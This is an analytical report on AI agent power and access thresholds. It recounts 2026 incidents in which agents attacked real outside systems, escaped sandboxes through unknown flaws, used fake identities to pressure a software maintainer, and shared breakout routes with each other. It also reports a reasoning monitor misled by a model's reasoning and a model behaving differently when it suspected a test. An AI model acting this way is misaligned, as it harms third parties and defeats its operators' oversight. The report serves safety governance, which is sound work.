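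An operator decides what access to grant a system, but has much less control over what the system obtains by itself or how skilfully it uses what it has.

### Why useful systems get more access

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let an agent do a task without approval. The company gains an amount *b* each time the agent succeeds and loses *h* each time it fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the permission is worth granting when

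*pb* > (1 − *p*)*h*

The company can therefore accept a loss of up to *bp*/(1 − *p*) per failure. If each success is worth $100, the limits are:

| Success rate | Largest loss per failure worth risking |
|---|---|
| 90% | $900 |
| 99% | $9,900 |
| 99.9% | $99,900 |

Each time the error rate falls tenfold, the company has a reason to grant permissions that could do roughly ten times as much damage. Failures under the riskiest of these permissions still cost an average of $90 to $100 per task at each limit in the table. A company that considers only its own losses will accept even more risk, and its limit doubles if customers bear half the damage.

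Stix and colleagues expected economic pressure of this kind. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an early example, in which a tester used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, when an engineering team would have needed weeks. An agent can do such a job only if it has permission to change a large part of a codebase, and a person who approved each change individually would lose most of the time saved.

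Little data exists on how permissions have grown as models have improved. Anthropic's study of tool calls found less human involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. This fits the argument if companies give complex tasks to their best models, but the study did not compare models. A company could get better evidence by comparing its access matrix before and after each model upgrade.

Some developers also restrict their most capable models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a further restriction that gives some users only specific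 outputs, such as a patch for a software flaw. These rules do not limit what an approved organisation can connect the model to, so they only partly counter the pressure to grant more access.

### Internet access that testers gave deliberately

Three organisations disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In all three cases, the testers had switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The cases differ in how the agents got internet access.

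The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents open internet access so they could download tools to solve a challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

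No agent tried to break out of the test environment. The agents' technical access was exactly what AISI had intended, but they used it for purposes that nobody had authorised. The results varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Access alone can't explain these differences, since every model had internet access. But the shares are not reliable estimates for each model, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. Even if the 44 uneventful runs had been independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

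AISI's security team discovered the problem on July 28, three days after it began, when general monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Rising capability eventually led AISI to grant less access, and staff must now justify internet access for each cybersecurity test instead of getting it by default.

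### Internet access left open by mistake

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the AISI case with four incidents involving Claude models that were supposed to have no internet access and were told they had none. Their task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left an internet connection open, and the models used it to enter real organisations' systems.

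| Model | What it reached | What it did when the target seemed real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 outside systems ran malicious software it had published; it then entered a security company's database | Concluded that everything was simulated and continued |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
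| An internal research model | One company's internet-facing application | Eventually stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Continued after it was unable to abort the task |

Anthropic did not notice any of this at the time. It began reviewing old tests on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity either.

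The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so the access had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. Claude examined the 9.2 million that software had selected and found no other case as serious.

These incidents required little hacking skill. In the three that Anthropic described in July, the models used basic methods and did not exploit any complex flaw. The models also differed in capability, and the earliest incident involved a version of a much older model. When an operator accidentally leaves a connection open, even a fairly weak agent may get far more access than anyone intended.

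What the agent then does depends on its propensity, meaning how readily it does something it is able to do. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had about the same capability as Mythos 5 but stopped in the original run. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers re-ran it.

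### Access gained by breaking a barrier

OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was working as its designers intended. According to OpenAI's first description (2026), the agents could use the network only to install software packages through an internal service. They were not supposed to browse the internet or, in most of the tests, communicate with one another, but they gained the ability to do both by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal service.

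They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

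OpenAI missed several opportunities to prevent this:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent leaving messages for others and using the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
- On July 5, after the agents had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed some of the routes they had used and resumed testing. The agents were back on the internet by July 8.
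- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected and contained itself.
- On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day it connected their activity to Hugging Face.

Capability mattered much more here than in Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand, and a model that could not find new software flaws would probably have stayed inside. The activity came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Once one agent finds a way through a barrier and shares it, less capable agents may be able to use it too.

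The number of agents made the problem worse. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used the unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. An auditor who looked at each agent's permissions separately would have seen about 1,200 isolated programs, but in practice the agents could share discoveries and divide up work.

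The tasks and the computing budget also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents most involved used unusually large amounts of computing for reasoning. AISI similarly found that some of its instructions had led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within the intended limits. An operator can reduce this kind of overreach without making the model less capable, by giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible or by limiting how long they may keep trying.

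The two companies' incidents suggest that an operator can set access independently of capability by leaving agents no route to the internet. Capability then makes little difference, whereas a filtered route restricts only agents that can't defeat the filter. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's agents always had a route to a service that was itself connected to the internet, and only the service's software kept them from using the internet freely. Removing the route makes agents less useful, since they can no longer install software.

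### What the incidents cannot measure

These are selected cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. There is no matching count of deployments without such incidents, so the rate could be high or very low.

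Even where organisations give the number of runs, the rates vary widely. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or about 8%. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, almost 2,000 times lower. The two organisations counted different kinds of behaviour under different conditions. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary use, because in both cases the agents' task was to attack something and the usual filters were off.

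Anthropic reports that the unwanted actions it describes in Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and were aimed at completing the user's task. The rate is low, but 0.01% of ten million outputs would still be 1,000.

### Overreach does not simply rise with capability

If more capable models were always more likely to go beyond their intended access, a capability score could serve as a warning of overreach. Recent Claude models do not follow this pattern. Anthropic tested several of them in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, gives the results:

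| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The two newer models, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, are at least as capable as the earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, on every cybersecurity test reported there. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, notes that Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding vulnerabilities. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

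A simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident gave similar results. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain the improvement. Training can also make behavior worse. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and system settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face incident.

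By contrast, AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Overreach can therefore rise or fall from one model to the next, and a capability score won't show whether it rose or fell.

The low figures for the newest Claude models also warrant some caution. Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in deployment.

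Propensity can change even when the model stays the same. OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same kind of task. It found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. A measure of propensity therefore describes a model in a particular deployment, much as a measure of power does.

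A single figure can also hide important differences. Opus 5.5 rarely left its sandbox, but it refused malicious requests least often of the models Anthropic compared as agents without the usual safeguards. It looks safer than its predecessors if the main worry is an agent exceeding its access to finish a task, but it may be worse if the worry is a user deliberately misusing an agent's legitimate access.

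Better behaviour may also lead companies to use a model more widely. An operator would expect about 39 oversteps in 100 scenarios like Anthropic's at a rate of 39%, and about 40 in 1,300 at 3.1%. If the lower rate led the operator to run the agent 13 times as often in such conditions, the total number of oversteps would hardly change.

### The same access in more capable hands

Capability also matters when an agent stays within its permissions. In a comparison Anthropic published with Opus 5.5, models had to shorten loading times on every page of a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. Opus 5 achieved smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved. Song and colleagues found a similar difference between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in their login experiment.

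In the web application example, the more capable model had a larger intended effect and did less accidental damage. When a deployment's main danger is a careless mistake, such as C deleting the wrong records, a better model may therefore reduce the risk even though it can do more.

Skill is more worrying if an agent is pursuing something its operator does not want or following an attacker's instructions. In the earlier example of B, an engineer who caught 95% of harmful changes still left a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed. If a more capable model disguised its changes well enough that the engineer caught only 80%, the chance would rise to 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, even though B's permissions and the approval rule had not changed.

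Automatic monitors can have the same weakness. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage and recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents tested but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. A limit depends less on the model if it is based on the agent's actions and ignores the agent's explanation.

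### Effective access and a margin for the model

A power threshold should count effective access, meaning everything a deployment can use in practice, including access nobody meant to give it. An auditor can find some of this access without testing the model's capability by testing the deployment from the inside, for instance by trying to open an internet connection from the machine the agent runs on. Anthropic lists careful checks of internet access among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

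The same check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no open connection until they broke through a barrier. For such cases the threshold needs a safety margin that counts some of what lies behind a barrier as already within reach. How much to count depends on the model's capability. An auditor can have a model at least as capable as the deployed one attack the barriers in advance, and count whatever it reaches. OpenAI is now investing in having its own models continuously test its isolation. A barrier that survives may still have undiscovered flaws, as OpenAI's did, so an auditor should leave a larger margin for models that are good at finding them.

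Propensity should affect the margin too, but a low propensity is only limited reassurance if the system is heavily used. If an agent oversteps in 3.1% of tempting situations, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰) of overstepping at least once in 100 of them. An auditor could reasonably use propensity to decide how closely to monitor access to things that are easy to restore. For access that could cause permanent and very serious harm, it would be safer to assume that the agent will eventually try to overstep.

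OpenAI has adopted a rule that ties supervision to a model's capability. Since the incident, it has required monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing with tools. For its more capable Astra class, the requirement also covers all other uses with tools. Two deployments with identical permissions can therefore need different supervision if one uses a stronger model.

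These results also go out of date. In its August risk assessment, Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". A new model should therefore trigger a new check, as should a major change to the agent's instructions, a larger reasoning budget, or a connection to more capable agents. If the operator replaced C's model, C would keep its credentials and its $50,000 spending limit, but the old tests of its barriers would no longer show what it could reach.

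## Combining the measures into a threshold

An auditor who has measured a deployment's permissions, resources, reach and irreversibility has four scores, but a threshold needs a single yes-or-no condition. The auditor could add the scores, multiply them, take the highest one, or instead forbid certain kinds of access outright.

### Four rules applied to A, B and C

Suppose the auditor scores each component from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). The scores below are invented. They cover A, the chat assistant with five million users; B, the coding agent whose changes go live automatically; and C, the operations agent with administrator credentials and $50,000 a day to spend. B appears twice because it has permission to write to a repository only, but has authority over a live service.

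| Deployment | Permissions | Resources | Reach | Irreversibility | Sum | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| B, counting permissions | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B, counting authority | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 27 | 3 |

The sum puts C well ahead, which seems right, but it lets low scores offset a high one. An agent that could permanently destroy a national archive but had little other power might score (1, 1, 1, 4), a total of 7. An agent that scored 2 on everything would total 8 and rank higher. The sum also understates the mistake about B, whose total rises by only one point when the auditor counts authority.

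Multiplying the measures gives zero whenever any one of them is zero. System A scores 0 and would still score 0 with five billion users. If system C's operator took away its money and other resources but left its administrator credentials, C's score would fall from 27 to 0, even though C could still delete the company's records.

Taking the highest score avoids both problems, but it doesn't show how many scores are high. A and C both get 3, although C has a 3 in three components and A in only one. The result can also depend entirely on one judgement. B meets a threshold of 3 if the auditor counts authority, but not if the auditor counts permissions.

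The correction to B is probably too small. If B can change a live service with two million customers, its scores for reach and irreversibility should rise too. Scores of (3, 1, 3, 2) would give a sum of 9, a product of 18 and a highest score of 3. The sum would put B almost level with C, so counting authority can matter more than the choice of rule.

A fixed prohibition needs no scores. For example, a rule might forbid any agent from changing a live service without a person's approval. B breaks this rule however low its other scores are. But the rule allows anything it does not mention, so an agent with a budget of $10 million could comply.

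Multiplication also treats the scores as true quantities, when they are only ranks. A score of 4 for reach does not mean twice as much reach as a score of 2. Suppose one agent scores (0, 4, 4, 4) and another scores (1, 1, 1, 1). Their products are 0 and 1, so the second agent ranks higher. If the auditor numbers the levels from 1 to 5 instead, the products become 125 and 16, and the order reverses.

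### Published scoring systems

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry group, uses a product in a method it released in November 2025:

system risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Attack Surface and Capability Metrics* rates each factor from 1 to 4, which avoids zeros. Overall scores up to 6 count as low risk, 7 to 24 as medium, and 25 or more as high. But a system with the maximum rating for impact and the minimum for everything else scores 4, so it still counts as low risk.

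A scoring system for software flaws in AI agents from OWASP, a software security organisation, includes a sum. As the security company Spektion explains, the assessor starts with the flaw's ordinary severity score out of 10 and gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, such as autonomy. The agent then adds

(10 − severity) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, and lower otherwise. For a flaw with a severity of 6, an agent that scores the maximum on one factor and zero on the rest adds at most 0.4 points, however dangerous that factor is. OWASP's guide includes a caveat about the difference between ranks and true measurements.

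*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses an agent's highest score to set its tier. It rates each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what actions it can take, how many systems it reaches and whether people can undo what it does. An agent belongs in the top tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or operates with full autonomy, and in the lowest tier only if it scores 1 on all twelve dimensions.

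A single high score can raise a system's tier, so a low average can't hide a serious danger. In the paper's examples, a decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes into the top tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records. However, none of the seven example agents ends up in the lowest tier, not even a tool that only suggests code for a programmer to accept. The paper also uses an average to help separate low from medium risk, but this never changes the result, because an agent that scores 1 on everything must average 1, and any higher score already rules out the lowest tier.

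One doubtful score can decide a system's tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as able to execute payments and purchases, but they score their example agent 1 for action authority, which they define as "read-only or advisory". Under their rules, full authority to execute transactions scores 3, which would move the agent from the middle tier to the top one. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

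They also expect some people to find the rule too strict because it might discourage tools like the voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that developers who learn of a danger early can build better protections, and that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.

Thresholds on several dimensions are hard to set even when they are kept separate. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* makes this criticism of Engin and Hand's proposal to add controls when a system crosses thresholds for decision authority, process autonomy or accountability. The idea is appealing, but it requires quantifying all three and choosing a threshold for each.

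### Levels based on the user's role

The four scores for A, B and C leave out how closely people supervise an agent. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) advises security teams to set the level of supervision separately for each kind of action. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently remove a legitimate message, so a team might let it read freely but require approval for deletions. Each decision has an expiry date, so someone has to reconsider it.

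*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes three ways to measure autonomy: by how well the agent performs tasks, by the agent's role, and by the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, use the user's role:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
- **L2, collaborator.** Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
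- **L3, consultant.** The agent takes the lead but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot continue alone, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
- **L5, observer.** The user can watch the agent and switch it off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, because a developer can run the same model with the same tools at any of the five levels. A highly autonomous agent can still have little power. For example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator can affect very little.

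Under one proposal, an outside body would issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would submit the agent along with evidence of how it interacts with users, and would have to renew the certificate if the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed.

To check the level, the outside body could first run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add more human involvement until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The agent's level would depend on the least involvement it needed. This test partly measures capability, so a weak agent that never asks for help might fail the unassisted tasks and receive an L3 rating. In real use, that agent would still act without supervision and could easily cause accidents.

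The difference between levels can also be small in practice. For example, Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so once a user gives a simple approval.

### Separate levels for allowed autonomy and capability

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a system used at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. It has one scale for what an agent may do without people and another for what it can do:

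| Level | Allowed autonomy (A1–A5) | Capability (C1–C5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a single task when a person calls on it | Recognises patterns or reasons in simple ways |
| 2 | Gives advice, and people take all the actions | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | Acts under supervision, and people can approve, reverse or limit the effects of its actions | Plans, uses tools and completes defined tasks |
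| 4 | Pursues goals within fixed limits, without approval for each step | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
| 5 | Acts under policies that people set in advance | Runs whole operations, monitors them and adapts |

A company chooses the allowed level as follows:

1. It assesses the capability of the whole system, not of each agent separately.
2. It treats that level as a ceiling, so a C3 system can run at A3 at most.
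3. It asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist.
4. If the risk is too high, it considers a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, it redesigns the system.

One of ExxonMobil's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its individual agents are rated C3, but the whole system is rated C4 because it can find a gap, work out the cause and start a repair. The company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Since the assessment covers the whole system, a company could not lower a system's rating by splitting one agent into several.

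Another system helps engineers in oil and gas fields, who review about 20,000 written reports a year. It could operate at A3, but ExxonMobil limits it to giving advice, at A2. The wrong equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well, and mistakes could endanger people.

This approach avoids combining capability and power into one number, but it still requires the hardest judgement, which is whether the risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil decides this with its existing risk questionnaire, and another company might decide differently. The approach's treatment of reversibility would also need care in B's case. Zheng and colleagues say people can reverse the changes a coding agent saves to a repository, unlike commands to a chemical process. This is correct for B's permission but doesn't account for the pipeline that releases B's changes.

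The capability ceiling can also be too strict. Knight Capital's order router followed fixed rules, so it would probably rate C1 and would be allowed to run only when a person invoked it. That restriction would have prevented the losses of 2012, but it would also prevent ordinary automated trading.

### Agent profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, keep an agent's scores separate in what they call an agentic profile. It covers autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5. They give four examples:

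| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy is the closest of the four to power. It depends on how much impact the agent can have and on whether its environment is simulated, "mediated" (it acts on the world only through people) or physical. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. Otherwise, scores range from 1, for a minor impact in a simulation, to 5, for near-complete control of a physical environment. Each step up in impact adds one point, as does each step from simulated to mediated to physical.

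Under this scheme, deployment A would not score zero, because people act on what it tells them. Deployment C is harder to place because it can delete records without going through a person, but its surroundings are neither simulated nor physical. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel had the same problem with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they describe as acting mainly through people but also directly through software. They also observe that efficacy rises dramatically when a company puts an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users, but the number of users is not part of their scoring grid.

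A regulator can use a profile to attach different precautions to different scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest continuous monitoring for highly autonomous agents, stronger safety measures for those with high efficacy, and better ways to check the behaviour of those with complex goals. Generality helps determine whether one industry's rules are enough. A regulator doing this would not need to calculate a total score, but it would have to set a threshold for each dimension.

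### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), offers guidance to organisations that deploy agents. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, which depends on its tools and permissions, from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved. Singapore launched the framework on January 22, 2026, according to Computer Weekly (2026), and published version 1.5 in May.

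A grid shows how a software agent's action-space and autonomy can vary separately. With a small action-space and little autonomy, the agent can list files but needs approval to read one. With a large action-space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and change files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With a large action-space and more autonomy, it can browse the web and write, test and release code by itself.

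IMDA then lists factors that affect how severe a harm would be, such as access to sensitive data and reversibility, and factors that affect how likely it is, such as autonomy and task complexity. Access to external systems belongs in both lists, because an agent with such access can leak data to outsiders and receive malicious instructions from them. The guidance has no formula for combining these factors.

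IMDA recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median, regardless of an agent's other characteristics. It also suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a very low rate may mean they approve everything without thinking.

One of IMDA's case studies is Dayos, a company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then created three tiers:

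| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Accounting updates, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, but act only after an engineer approves |
| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes | Nothing |

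Tier 3 is a fixed prohibition, and the other tiers allow more autonomy where the risk is lower. But Dayos may be too confident in treating all Tier 1 actions as fully reversible. If the agent gives an impostor access to an account, staff can revoke the access later, but the impostor will still know whatever they read. Asking the user to confirm the action does not prevent this if the user is the impostor.

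### Shu and Wei's formula and boundaries

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a product of quantities instead of ranks. They measure the power of a "node", which can be a person, an institution or an AI system, as

decision-energy density = λ × ι × ρ

where λ is the number of decisions per unit of time, ι is their average impact, and ρ is their reach, meaning how many processes or people each one affects. They then multiply by φ, the share of decisions that can take effect without anyone substantially reversing them:

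control mass = λ × ι × ρ × φ

Multiplication makes more sense here than with ranks. If an agent makes 200 decisions a day, each with an impact of $50 on each of three customers, its total impact is 200 × $50 × 3 = $30,000 a day. If half the decisions can take effect without being substantially reversed, its control mass is 15,000. But the formula uses the average impact, so it gives the same result for 1,000 decisions worth $1 each and one decision worth $1,000. Shu and Wei accept that "energy" is a metaphor and that researchers still need to calibrate their model with real cases.

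They also propose three boundaries, which work as fixed prohibitions:

- **Irreversible decisions.** AI may not carry out any decision that would be very costly to reverse.
- **Critical resources.** AI may not directly control resources such as weapons, computing clusters, energy systems, privileged credentials or capital accounts.
- **Self-expansion.** AI may not increase its own permissions, computing or connections faster than a small fixed rate, ε, without outside approval.

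C has administrator credentials, so it would break the rule on critical resources. It would probably also break the rule on irreversible decisions. An auditor could establish most of this from C's permissions, without testing its model.

### Whether the stabilisation theorem holds

Shu and Wei's main theorem is that if all three boundaries hold, every AI system's control mass stays below a fixed limit that is lower than the control mass of the most powerful human institution. People would therefore remain in control even if nobody could prove that the AI always behaved well.

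The proof does not establish a fixed limit. The three boundaries do not restrict the number of reversible decisions, and in Shu and Wei's model that number keeps rising as long as the AI has computing power available. The rule on self-expansion limits only the speed of growth. If ε allowed an AI system's authority to grow each year by 5% of its starting level, that authority would double in 20 years and keep rising.

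Shu and Wei assume that human control stays larger than the AI's. They write that human institutions "retain residual control because they are required to authorize" irreversible actions, expansion and the release of critical resources. But they never calculate a minimum for human control mass, so they cannot show that it exceeds the AI's.

A simple example contradicts the theorem as stated. Suppose a board makes one irreversible decision every ten days, with an impact of 1,000 and a reach of 1, so its control mass is 100 per day. An AI system makes 10,000 small, reversible price changes a day, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and nobody reverses them. The system controls no critical resources and cannot expand itself, so it stays within all three boundaries. But its control mass is 10,000 per day, a hundred times the board's.

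Shu and Wei could limit the comparison to irreversible decisions, critical resources and expansion, as they do at the end of their proof, but the theorem would then show little more than that people control these matters if AI is not allowed to. A person who approves every request also counts as being in control, even though Shu and Wei warn that human approval may be only a formality. A useful proof would need evidence that people sometimes refuse.

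The boundaries may still be good rules, since a ban on irreversible decisions limits harm whether or not the theorem is true. Shu and Wei expect companies to weaken them in small steps that each seem reasonable, such as automating low-risk actions and then giving the agent more tools. A score that adds up these changes could show the trend before anyone breaks a boundary.

### Matching triggers to threats

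Any single total treats all dangers as if they had the same causes. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, instead trace the paths by which a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances could lead to harm, and estimate how likely and severe each harm would be. Tracing paths also helps with choosing thresholds, because different harms have different requirements:

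| Threat | What the harm requires | Suitable trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on biological weapons | A knowledgeable model and a malicious reader | Capability |
| Mass persuasion | A persuasive model and a large audience | Capability and reach |
| Sabotage by the agent | Important access and enough skill to avoid being stopped | Access and capability |
| Prompt injection | Untrusted inputs, sensitive access and a way to act | A combination of permissions |
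| Accidents | Access to something that matters | Power |
| A fault in many copies at once | Many copies that can act | Resources and reach |

Advice on biological weapons can be dangerous even from deployment A, which has no permissions. This risk therefore needs a capability trigger that applies no matter how little the system can do by itself.

The opposite is true of accidents, as Knight Capital's router shows. Better models may make fewer mistakes. If a company had to wait for a high capability score before adding spending limits or testing its backups, the least reliable agents might therefore have the weakest protection.

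Sabotage requires both access and some capability. An agent with no access to anything important cannot do much damage, and one that cannot plan or hide its actions is easier to stop. Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings also requires both. Because an agent's capacity for subterfuge is hard to test, a regulator should probably set the capability requirement low when access is extensive.

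When a harm requires several things, an auditor can use the lowest of their scores, because the harm cannot happen if one is missing. The auditor can then take the highest score among the different harms as the overall result, because a system that can cause even one serious harm is dangerous. Suppose C scores 3 for access, 1 for subterfuge and 0 for knowledge of weapons. Sabotage requires both access and subterfuge, so it scores 1. Accidents require only access, so they score 3, and advice on weapons requires only knowledge, so it scores 0. The overall result is 3.

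The overall result is less useful than the reason for it, and separate triggers make it easier to require the right precaution. C's operator, for example, needs spending limits and tested backups. A filter for questions about weapons would do nothing to prevent the most likely harm from C.

### A two-way table of duties

A regulator could still use a table to set basic duties, as long as a low score for power could not cancel a high one for capability, or the reverse. The following design is only an illustration. It uses three levels of capability:

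- **Low.** Tests indicate that the model can neither give serious help with weapons nor hide harmful actions from competent supervisors.
- **Moderate.** The model might hide harmful actions or get around some barriers.
- **High.** The model could give serious help with weapons or defeat most available safeguards.

To score power, the auditor starts with the higher of the authority and resources scores, which measure a system's means of acting. The auditor then adds 1 if reach is 3 or more and another 1 if irreversibility is 3 or more, capping the total at 4. Totals of 0 or 1 count as limited power, 2 as moderate, and 3 or 4 as extensive. A gets 1, B gets 3 if the auditor counts authority, and C gets 4.

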